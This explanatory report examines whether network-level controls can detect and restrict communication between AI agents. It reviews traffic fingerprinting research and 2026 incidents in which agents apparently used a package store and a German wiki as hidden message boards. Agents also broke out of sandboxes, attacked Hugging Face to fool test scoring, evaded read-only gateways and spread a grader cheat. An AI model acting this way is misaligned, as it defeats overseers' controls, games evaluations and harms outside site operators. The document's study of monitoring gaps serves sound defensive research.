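# Can network-level controls detect and restrict communication between autonomous AI agents?

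## What can a network see of an agent, and what could it stop?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and calls other programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. Organisations now run many agents at once on the same networks. Agents that can reach the same machines can pass information to one another, whether or not anyone wants them to. In 2026, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did this through an internal store of software packages.

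A developer who wants to prevent this can change a model's training or monitor the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. A network-level control instead observes, blocks, limits or labels the traffic between machines. It needs no access to the model, so people who did not build the model and cannot inspect it, including most people who run agents, can still use it. However, its only source of information is the traffic.

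### One task, followed across the network

The language model inside an agent never accesses the network directly. It produces text, some of which is structured requests to use tools. An ordinary program carries out each request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, calls this arrangement a contract between the application and the model.

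Take an ambiguous factual question that sends an agent to the web. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of many such tasks alongside the agents' own logs. In one of them the agent searched, fetched a page, searched again and wrote up an answer. The page fetch goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's program calls the model. It sends the question, and a list of the available tools, to the model provider's servers over an encrypted connection.
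2. The response comes back on the same connection. Instead of an answer it holds a tool call: the name of a tool and its arguments, here the page to fetch.
3. The program needs a numerical address for the site, so it sends a name lookup to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names.
4. It opens a second connection, to the site itself, and requests the page, which the site sends back.
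5. The program passes the page's text to the model provider, together with everything said earlier in the conversation. The model then either calls another tool or writes its final reply.

Each round repeats the earlier messages, so uploads to the model provider tend to grow as a task goes on. A task also produces many flows, where a flow is the packets that two network endpoints exchange over one connection. Li and colleagues collected 3,114 task runs, which produced 276,417 flows, or about 89 per run. Coding and data-analysis tasks averaged about 40 flows, while tasks in which the agent operated other applications, for instance by clicking through a shop or a forum in a browser, averaged about 219.

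Some tools leave much less evidence on the network. When a developer enables Anthropic's web search, it runs on Anthropic's servers, so the search never crosses the developer's network. Li and colleagues found that when Claude Code, a coding agent, ran a search, most of the traffic was with the model provider, while fetching a page added name lookups and downloads. An operator who blocks every destination except the model provider may think the agent is offline, but if the provider also runs searches for it, the agent can still read the web through that connection.

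Other tools never leave the machine at all. Editing a file or running a local program generates no network traffic.

### What encryption hides

Nearly all of this traffic travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that web browsers use. TLS hides the prompts, tool calls, pages and answers from anyone between the two ends, but an observer there can still see the addresses of those ends and the number, size, direction and timing of the packets.

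Traffic fingerprinting is the attempt to infer from these outward signs which program produced the traffic or what it was doing. Agent traffic reveals more than chatbot traffic because agents' tools produce traffic with different rhythms. For example, in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) observed a text description, then a wait, then a large burst of data when an agent generated an image.

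One server often hosts many sites, so a client has to name the site it wants before encryption is in place, and the name crosses the network in readable form. This is still true of TLS 1.3. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), a standard published in March 2026, lets a client hide this name by encrypting its real opening message and wrapping it in an outer one with innocuous contents. An onlooker then learns which hosting company the client is contacting, but not which site.

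Rescorla and colleagues warn that encrypting the destination's name does not hide its identity on its own. An unencrypted name lookup reveals the name before the connection starts, and a site that has an address to itself can be identified by that address. Both leaks can also be closed, since encrypted lookups exist and many sites share addresses. Designers of controls that rely on readable names should probably plan for having fewer of them. However, encrypting the name does not hide packet sizes and timing during the rest of the connection.

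### Four places to watch from

How much of this an observer can read, and what the observer can do about it, depends on position.

The operator of the agents' own network can see the most, because traffic leaving its machines passes through its equipment. It can block any of that traffic, or use an allowlist to block every destination it hasn't approved. It can also read the content if it routes traffic through a gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Jones's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes as a way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. The latest release from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project puts the name of the requested tool in a header of each web request, so a gateway can permit one tool and refuse another without parsing the message body. The header is encrypted in transit,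 so this helps only an operator whose gateway decrypts the traffic.

Even the operator can't see everything agents do. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, study agents that employees run without approval. They point out that network traffic shows a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same model provider. The operator also loses sight of laptops when they leave the office, and an agent whose model runs on the laptop itself makes no model calls over the network.

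A cloud provider that rents out the machines on which agents run can observe their traffic metadata across many customers at once, and can disconnect a machine or close an account. It ordinarily can't read the content of encrypted connections. A major exception is that cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock also sell access to models, and whoever runs the model receives the prompts and tool results in a form the model can process. Cloud companies also handle incoming traffic for other people's websites. Rescorla and colleagues describe one set-up in which the company ends the encrypted connection itself and can read the request, and another in which it relays the connection to the site without being able to decrypt it.

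The destination website's operator can see the full request, including anything the agent posts there, but not the model call that led to the visit or the agent's visits to other sites. If the model provider's servers fetched the page, the request comes from the provider's address, and the operator may not be able to tell whose agent it was. The operator can block a visitor, slow it down or require a login, but only on its own site.

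An internet provider, or a state that can tap or instruct one, sits between all of these parties and sees the least of each. It sees addresses, sizes, timing and often the site's name, as does the eavesdropper in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It can block sites by name, and *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Bortzmeyer, 2026) notes that censors sometimes do this, for example in Russia. Blocking by address is cruder because it also blocks every other site at that address. Traffic between two machines in the same data centre does not have to pass through an internet provider.

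### Four questions that run together

Asking whether a network can detect agents talking to each other raises at least four questions: whether something is an agent, what it is doing, whether it is communicating with another agent, and whether anyone authorised that communication. A good answer to one is not evidence about the others.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents are hard to recognise by behaviour because every agent has a "behavioural twin", meaning the same program connected to some service other than a language model. A script that installs software, for example, holds a connection open and runs commands just as an agent does. A detector that looks only at behaviour must treat the twins alike, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script. They tested two simple rules of this kind on one workstation, with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, and both rules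 flagged every twin. The test was small, and it ran on the machine itself, where the rules could also use the tree of running processes, which a network observer cannot see. Canale and Soulis also concede that finer behavioural signs, such as the way model responses stream out in small pieces, might distinguish the twins.

Knowing the identity of the remote service helped. But agents reach models by many routes, including resellers, relays under arbitrary names and models on the same machine, and Canale and Soulis's catalogue already needed 184 entries.

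Telling what an agent is doing is sometimes easier, since a search and a page fetch produce different traffic. But traffic is little help in inferring the agent's purpose, because an agent writing malicious code makes much the same connections as one writing any other code.

One machine's traffic may not show whether an agent is communicating with another agent, because communication involves a pair or a group. *Coordination* goes further than communication and means that agents adjust what they do in response to information received from one another, whether or not this was authorised. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) includes 3,970 traffic captures from teams of two to five agents, some connected all to all and others through a central planner. Different tasks produced distinct packet counts, sizes, bursts and timing. However, the researchers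 had built these teams, so every capture contained agents working together, and it is harder to pick such a team out of an ordinary day's traffic.

Packets do not show whether communication between agents is authorised. That depends on who the agents are and what rules apply to them, and much of this communication is intended. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own case, says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, since OpenAI trains and deploys agents that work in teams. Agents can use a common standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), to discover one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard. Its users include Huawei, whose phone assistant hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. An exchange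 of this kind can look identical to a forbidden one in network traffic. A network can tell them apart only if it can identify each agent and somebody has written down which agents may talk to which.

### Three routes from one agent to another

In the simplest case, one agent's machine connects directly to the other's. The packets carry both addresses, so an operator who controls the network between the machines can log or block the connection. Agents that use A2A openly are easy to find in this way.

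A shared service is a system that several agents can reach, such as a package store or a wiki. One agent can write something there and another can read it, perhaps hours later. The network then carries two flows, each between an agent and a service it has permission to use, so there is no flow between the agents to block. The service's own records are a better place to look for the exchange. The OpenAI agents communicated through shared services, and the evaluation group METR counted about 1,200 of them exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

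Covert channels are paths that carry information although nobody designed them to. A storage channel uses some state that one party can change and another can check, and a timing channel uses the timing of events. The line between covert channels and shared services is blurry. A package store exists to hold files, so a note left in it could count as either misuse of a shared service or a storage channel, depending on how narrowly one reads the designers' intentions. For a network operator, the practical difference is how much ordinary activity would have to stop to close the path.

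### Scoring a detector

Accuracy, the most commonly quoted measure of detection, can be very misleading. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods of traffic analysis on 209 agent runs, of which 20 were malicious. All 13 scored above 90% accuracy, but a detector that never flagged anything would have done so too, because 189 of the runs were harmless. The study looked for misuse rather than communication between agents, but the same arithmetic applies.

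*Recall* is the share of target cases that a detector flags. A method called FlowLens had an accuracy of 92.3% but a recall of 20%, catching 4 of the 20 malicious runs. Another method, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17, or 85%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. FlowLens flagged none of the 189 innocent cases, and Deep Fingerprinting flagged 2, or about 1.1%.

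The person who has to act on the alerts cares most about *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. Deep Fingerprinting raised 19 flags and 17 were correct, a precision of 89%. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all examined cases that the detector should flag. In the test, it was almost one in ten. If only one run in a thousand were malicious and the detector performed equally well, it would raise about twelve false alarms for every true one.

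## What happened when agents communicated without permission in 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages without permission in at least two places. One was a package store inside the company's research network, where OpenAI had cut off direct internet access. The other was a little-used German wiki on the open web. OpenAI let the agents read websites but not post on them. Both episodes tested a network-level control against agents that had a reason to get past it.

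### Messages in the package store

The July episode took place during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them install these from an internal store, which ran on the commercial product Artifactory. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the store was meant to reduce outside access, because agents would no longer have to contact public package sites. In effect, the store was one of the few entries on an allowlist of services the agents could reach.

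Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck started looking for other ways to pass, and the store was one of the few things they could access.

Agents had already used the store for messages during training. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. They did this with a login that OpenAI had given to all of them, so they didn't have to break into anything.

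*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence on the scale of the July exchanges. Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, and they did the work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. Within a few hours of the first message on what became the main message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

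About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

The figure of over 70,000 counts messages and files, not conversations or agents. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that a few thousand more remained among the entries they could not sort. The count leaves out everything from May and June. It also covers only one area of the store, though OpenAI estimated that this area held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the store in the period. Agents also passed some material through outside services, including Hugging Face.

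The finer details may be unreliable. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine. That period officially began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and expect that they missed others. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. I expect these problems to affect the account of who did what, and why, more than the rough totals, which anyone with the store's contents could count again.

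### What the internet block did and did not do

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through the package store, which could fetch material from outside on an agent's behalf. Agents had also reached the internet through the store in May and again on 8 July, two days after OpenAI rebuilt it.

The agents got out this way by exploiting flaws in the store's software, which a vendor can fix. Leaving messages was much easier. Wijk and colleagues note that it took only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages, and that the product's designers had not tried to keep different users' activity separate. A fully patched store might therefore have kept the agents off the internet while still letting them communicate with each other.

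This is a fairly pure case of the shared-service problem. A firewall between the sandboxes would have had no traffic to block. OpenAI could have closed the message board by giving each agent its own copy of the store or by making the store truly read-only for the agents. Either change would presumably have reduced convenience or required more computing, but would have been less of a burden than doing without packages.

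### Three alerts in three weeks

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI observed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

The first alert came from network activity on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries the numbered entry points of other machines to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store to post messages to each other and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, possibly because a port sweep is not very surprising in a test of hacking skill.

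OpenAI's monitoring raised the second alert on 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought the store down late on 4 July. This time responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

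However, OpenAI had dealt with the break-in but not with the agents' communication. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much it mattered, although responders had found it more than a week earlier. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had a new message board on the rebuilt store. Some of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. If so, wiping the store could not have removed the habit.

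Agents extracted the first data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The third alert came on 19 July, more than eight days after data first left Hugging Face. A security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity (requests to the systems that control what each account may do) connected with the package store. By then, agents had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the tool detected their activity there, so even this alert was not a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

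OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 repositories (separate collections within the store) that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, which led the company to conclude that its own agents were probably behind the attack. OpenAI later removed the store from that research environment and has since begun limiting outbound access across its research network to a tightly controlled set of destinations.

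### Would better detection have helped?

The three alerts were triggered by a port sweep, an outage and odd account activity, not by the communication itself. These were side effects of what the agents did with the board or alongside it. A smaller group that quietly traded test answers might not have set off any of the alerts.

The store's contents would have been much more informative. Wijk and colleagues examined an area that held about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million belonged to messages and files. Their rough impression was that under 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package store. An administrator who sampled a few hundred entries would very likely have seen that something was wrong.

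OpenAI has put more hope in monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it has expanded since the incident. It estimates that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If we count the breach from 11 July, the page would have come at most about a day and a half after the new message board appeared, which would have been far better than an alert eight days late.

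I would not rely too heavily on this estimate, though. OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail, when it already knew what to look for. It also published no false-positive rate, which matters because a monitor can catch almost anything if it is allowed to raise enough alarms.

A more basic problem is that OpenAI had an earlier warning. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it found the message board, but nobody decided to act on it. Stopping that one run would probably not have been enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were launched from 7 July onwards. If staff had treated the board as a serious problem in June, however, they could have closed it before those agents started.

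OpenAI's new procedure addresses this. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents were allowed to share their work on 71 mathematics problems. One agent found a way to cheat the automatic grader. The trick spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had got all 34 remaining problems marked as solved.

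### A wiki the agents were only supposed to read

The agents in the wiki case had to look up facts on the web, apparently against a time limit, and they used the wiki to leave each other answers. They also exchanged tips for getting around their restrictions, although they were not being tested on hacking.

Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant site for German-speaking programmers, on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and dropped to zero on 22 June. A final burst of activity on 1 and 2 July was on a different topic.

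OpenAI's control relied on the web convention that a request to fetch a page should leave the site unchanged. The agents' traffic seems to have passed through a gateway that allowed fetching from almost anywhere and refused most other kinds of request. But websites don't have to follow the convention, and the wiki's old software let fetch requests change the site. Willison also describes agents misusing an exception that the gateway made for an approved destination. The gateway was applying its rules, but they didn't restrict the agents as their designers expected.

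Stricter rules might not have solved this, because fetching a page always sends some information, even if only the page's name. A reader commenting on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers' report on the case, pointed out that some sites publish their visitor logs. On such a site, requesting a page adds a line that other people can read.

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar, earlier incident. Agents requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which left their database queries and someone's access key in a public log. It isn't clear that other agents ever read the log. Another commenter suggested giving agents stored copies of web pages on a server with no connection to the live sites. This prevents agents from leaving data in those sites' logs, but they can't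 see anything newer than the copies.

Hesse (2026) reports in *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* that the agents at times created about 400 pages a day on the board, while an administrator deleted about 100. The agents also noticed the deletions and made backup copies.

Blocking the agents' edits would have been more effective than deleting them, at least for a while. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so refusing all edits from Azure would have barely affected its human users. A busy site would have a harder choice. The agents might also have moved elsewhere, since they discussed ways to avoid detection and were already trying other sites.

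Information was more divided between parties here than in the package store case. The moderator noticed the posting within about nine days, before most of the posts were made, but could not stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could stop them, and its gateway presumably handled their requests, so it could at least in principle have seen a surge of visits from many agents to one obscure wiki.

### How outsiders found the posts

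Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have connected the wiki with the company until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd then went looking for rogue agents on the open web. They had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. Willison recounts that they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent with read-only access might be able to write to, and based their search on its answer.

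In the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter report evidence linking the posts to OpenAI. The posts came at superhuman speed and dealt with the sort of technical question that AI companies use in evaluations. About half of the users had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs pointed to Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees.

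None of this was conclusive on its own. Anyone can choose a username, and Azure has many customers. Microsoft could presumably have matched the addresses to an account, but an outsider could only see from the logs which cloud the edits came from.

The published counts differ because they cover different things:

- The "more than 15,000" edits in Seetharaman and Satter's story are edits by agents on DseWiki.
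- SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts, also for DseWiki alone.
- The widely quoted figure of 18,000 covers a handful of public wikis between 11 May and 22 June, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, although several outlets assign all of it to the German site.
- Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that the posts carried 3,700 different names. This is not a count of agents, as the agents picked the names themselves and one agent could use several.

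### What OpenAI said

OpenAI first responded on 4 September, saying that it could not comment meaningfully on a report it had not seen. It also disputed that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. A day later it called the episode the "wiki incident". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" and that the industry needed standards for reporting such cases.

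OpenAI did not say when it had found out about the agents' posts. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said it was some weeks before September. The researchers suspected June, because visits from OpenAI came shortly before the agents stopped posting. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues on this evidence that the company knew before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents turn a website into a message board only days before the 27 June alert, when other staff found agents doing the same in the package store. But the visits do not show who knew what, or whether the two groups of staff ever spoke.

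Outsiders made the agents' activity on the German wiki public, but OpenAI's employees visited the wiki in June, possibly because of an internal alert. If so, that would contradict the popular view, stated by Stan (2026) in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, that no automated monitoring caught the activity.

### How much remains undiscovered

Other people soon found more sites. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had an AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases from the published posts. Within about a week, his group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the activity was unconfirmed. The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company's agents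 had written them.

This way of searching is biased toward agents that write readable text on public pages and reuse the same names and phrases. It would miss agents that used a private service or left no text, so the number of known sites is better treated as a minimum.

In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the first under its new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that the affected site's operator, not OpenAI, had again discovered and reported the activity.

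## What does encrypted traffic reveal about an agent?

People discovered the agents' messages in 2026 by reading them in the package store or on a public wiki. A network observer who can't decrypt the traffic can see little more than the sizes, directions and timing of packets. This is enough to tell known agents apart fairly well, and often to guess which model is answering and what the conversation is about. It is much less useful for telling whether an agent is doing something malicious. Researchers have mostly not tested whether traffic patterns alone can distinguish agents from ordinary software.

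### How fingerprinting works

TLS hides what a message contains but barely disguises its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives the length of the encrypted data as the length of the original plus a small constant. Model providers usually stream their responses, sending each word or fragment as soon as the model produces it. An onlooker therefore sees a series of small packets whose sizes follow the lengths of the fragments and whose timing follows the speed of the model.

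A fingerprinting experiment has four steps:

1. Capture the packets. A recording program notes every packet that passes some point between the agent and the services it uses.
2. Reduce them to numbers. The contents are unreadable, so the researchers keep only each packet's size, its direction and the time it passed. A short exchange might become "1,400 bytes out at 0 ms, 180 bytes in at 450 ms, 172 bytes in at 475 ms". Many methods condense this list further, for example into bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in the same direction.
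3. Train a classifier. The researchers generate the traffic themselves, so they know what produced each recording, or trace, and can label it. The classifier is a program that learns which patterns go with which label.
4. Test the classifier on traces that were not in its training data, and count how often it picks the right label.

If the same question appears in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well just by recognising that question. To avoid this, McDonald and Bar Or held back a fifth of their phrasings for the test, and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* kept all repetitions of a question in the same set.

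Since at least 2002, researchers have used this technique to guess which websites people visit over encrypted connections, including through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Eight of the 13 methods that Li and colleagues tried on agents come from this work. Later studies of real Tor traffic and changing network conditions found that methods that work well in the laboratory may not work as well outside it.

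### Why a fixed set of programs is easier

Most published scores come from tests on a fixed set of programs, which researchers call a closed world. Every trace in such a test comes from a program on the classifier's list of, say, ten candidates, so the classifier only has to pick the most likely one and never has to recognize that a trace comes from none of them.

On a real network, almost every trace comes from a program the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. A classifier that always picks the nearest candidate would misidentify all of these traces, including those from software updates and video calls. An open-world test includes traces from programs that were absent from training, so the classifier also needs a threshold for how close a match has to be. A stricter threshold misidentifies fewer unknown programs but rejects more genuine matches.

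Identifying the model behind a response also gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark*, accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty. The accuracy of a simpler classifier, which used 35 measurements per trace instead of 168, fell from 76.0% to 48.8%.

Researchers also tend to skip working out which packets belong together. The same benchmark assumes that the observer can correctly split the traffic into separate exchanges, and Li and colleagues ran each task in its own isolated network. On an office laptop, an agent's packets are mixed with those of the browser, the mail program and perhaps a second agent.

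### Which agent is it?

Zhang and colleagues built a system called AgentPrint to identify which of 50 agents a person was using. The agents ran on a provider's servers, so the eavesdropper in the experiment recorded the traffic between the user and the provider, not the traffic between the agents and other services.

Agents don't always behave in a characteristic way. An email-writing agent asked a casual health question, for example, answers it as any chatbot would. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each agent to suggest requests that matched its abilities, then refined these using its documentation and case studies. They cut the resulting traffic traces into short slices of time, counted the packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

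On the fixed set, AgentPrint identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866, averaged over the 50 agents. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. AgentPrint scored higher, at 0.924, when identifying which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing.

The researchers also ran an open-world test, which included agents that were not in the classifier's training data. The median score per agent was above 0.85 on the fixed set and above 0.80 in the open-world test, a surprisingly small drop. However, the added traffic also came from agents, so the test doesn't show how AgentPrint would handle other network traffic. The researchers also designed the requests to trigger each agent's special functions. An unrelated request, such as asking the email agent about a headache, would leave the kind of generic trace they were trying to avoid.

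Even imperfect identification of agents can seriously harm privacy. Zhang and colleagues guessed people's occupations from the mix of agents they preferred. For 49 volunteers, the correct one of 12 occupational groups was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with about 25% for three random guesses. A company that fingerprints its employees' agents will probably also learn about the employees.

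### Which model is answering?

The most quoted result from *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* is a balanced accuracy of 97.7% at identifying the model from its traffic. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each candidate, so a classifier can't score well just by favouring the most common one. The abstract and introduction give the 97.7% figure, but the results table gives 95.7%. For guessing the category of a question, the abstract gives 76.7% and the results give 67.4%. The lower figures are safer to use, and they are still far above chance, which is 10% for models and 16.7% for categories.

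Despite the word "cloud" in the title, the researchers ran ten fairly small open models on their own server, so every model had the same hardware and much the same software around it. A commercial service has changing loads, several data centres and a longer route to the customer, all of which could make the timing less distinct.

Most of the identifying information came from bursts. A classifier using only burst measurements scored 94.2%, while one using only the total volume and direction of traffic scored 30.2%. The researchers also measured the leak in a way that didn't depend on a particular classifier's performance. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information, and they estimated that the byte counts of the bursts alone supplied 3.02 bits.

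This fingerprint may be fragile. Each model's smallest burst hardly varied in size between responses, but there were eight different sizes across the ten models. The researchers suspect that these differences come from small technical records that the serving software adds to the stream. If so, the classifier was partly recognising the message format, and a provider could change its fingerprint by changing that format. The classifier did separate two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B, with a recall of 100% for one and 96.7% for the other, but it may need retraining whenever the service changes.

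### What is the conversation about?

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations with commercial AI services about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and put each version to each of 28 models 100 times. As background, they also asked each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, once each. They added stray spaces to the questions so that the providers could not return stored answers. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and timing of the responses.

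Each classifier's score is its precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Its scores for Google's models were 82% to 84%, and its lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes were usually much more informative than timing.

This is strong evidence that the topic leaks, though the task was easier than real surveillance in at least two ways. First, the target was a single narrow question, repeated thousands of times. Second, the background questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses, so presumably few resembled the target. A question about the legality of tax avoidance might produce an answer very similar to the target's, and an eavesdropper would need to tell them apart. McDonald and Bar Or project that an eavesdropper could often avoid false alarms even if only one conversation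 in 10,000 were on the topic. However, 11,716 background questions are too few to rule out a couple of false alarms in every 10,000.

McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions to chatbots, but they expect longer conversations to leak more. An agent's connection to its model provider carries much longer exchanges, with tool calls and the results of earlier steps.

### What is the agent doing?

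The most detailed evidence on agents that run on the user's side comes from ANT, a dataset by Li and colleagues that appeared in autumn 2026. They ran 20 tasks with five combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with three models, OpenAI's Codex, and Qwen Code. Seventeen were ordinary tasks, such as fixing bugs, answering questions from the web, checking scientific claims, and operating a shop or forum in a browser. The other three were misuse tasks, in which the agent wrote attack code, tried to break out of a restricted programming environment, or attacked a deliberately vulnerable web shop.

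The researchers matched packets to steps in the 3,114 runs using the step start times in the agents' logs. An AI model then described the steps, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 47 groups, such as searching, reading files and installing software. They hid the network addresses from the classifiers to prevent them from using the addresses as a shortcut. A real operator would normally know the addresses and might do better than these results suggest.

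The first test was to recognise which of five scenarios a run belonged to. The best of the 13 methods was right 72.7% of the time and the worst 43.1%. Always guessing the most common scenario would have been right 34% of the time. The methods often confused answering general questions with assessing scientific evidence, probably because in both cases an agent searches, reads and writes an answer.

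Li and colleagues then retrained eight of the methods on parts of the traffic. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when the methods used only the agent's calls to its model, and fell by 4.3 when those calls were excluded. The visits to other sites contained some information, but much of it seems to have been noise to these methods. An observer who can see only the connection to the model provider may therefore lose very little accuracy.

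Recognising single steps was harder. Eight methods sorted about 2,100 segments of traffic into the 47 groups, with accuracies between 35.5% and 46.2%. Always answering "search" would have scored about 25%. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the segments but over 91% of each method's correct answers. Some of the steps a security team would most want to notice were rare. The test data contained five attempts to exploit a flaw and two to bypass a restriction. None of the 47 groups was for leaving a message for another agent.

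Fingerprints may also depend on how the agents are organised. In one test in *A Large-Scale Benchmark*, classifiers recognised a team's task 83% of the time when the team had the same structure as the teams in the training data, but only 52% of the time when it had a different one.

### Is it doing harm?

In a test where 90% of the runs were harmless, FlowLens and at least one other method had an accuracy above 90% but a low recall. Seven of the 13 methods detected fewer than half of the malicious runs. The table compares several methods with a rule that labels every run harmless. The last column shows balanced accuracy, calculated from the other figures.

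| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless" | 90.4% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| YaTC, NetMamba (each) | 92.8% | 5 | 0 | 62% |
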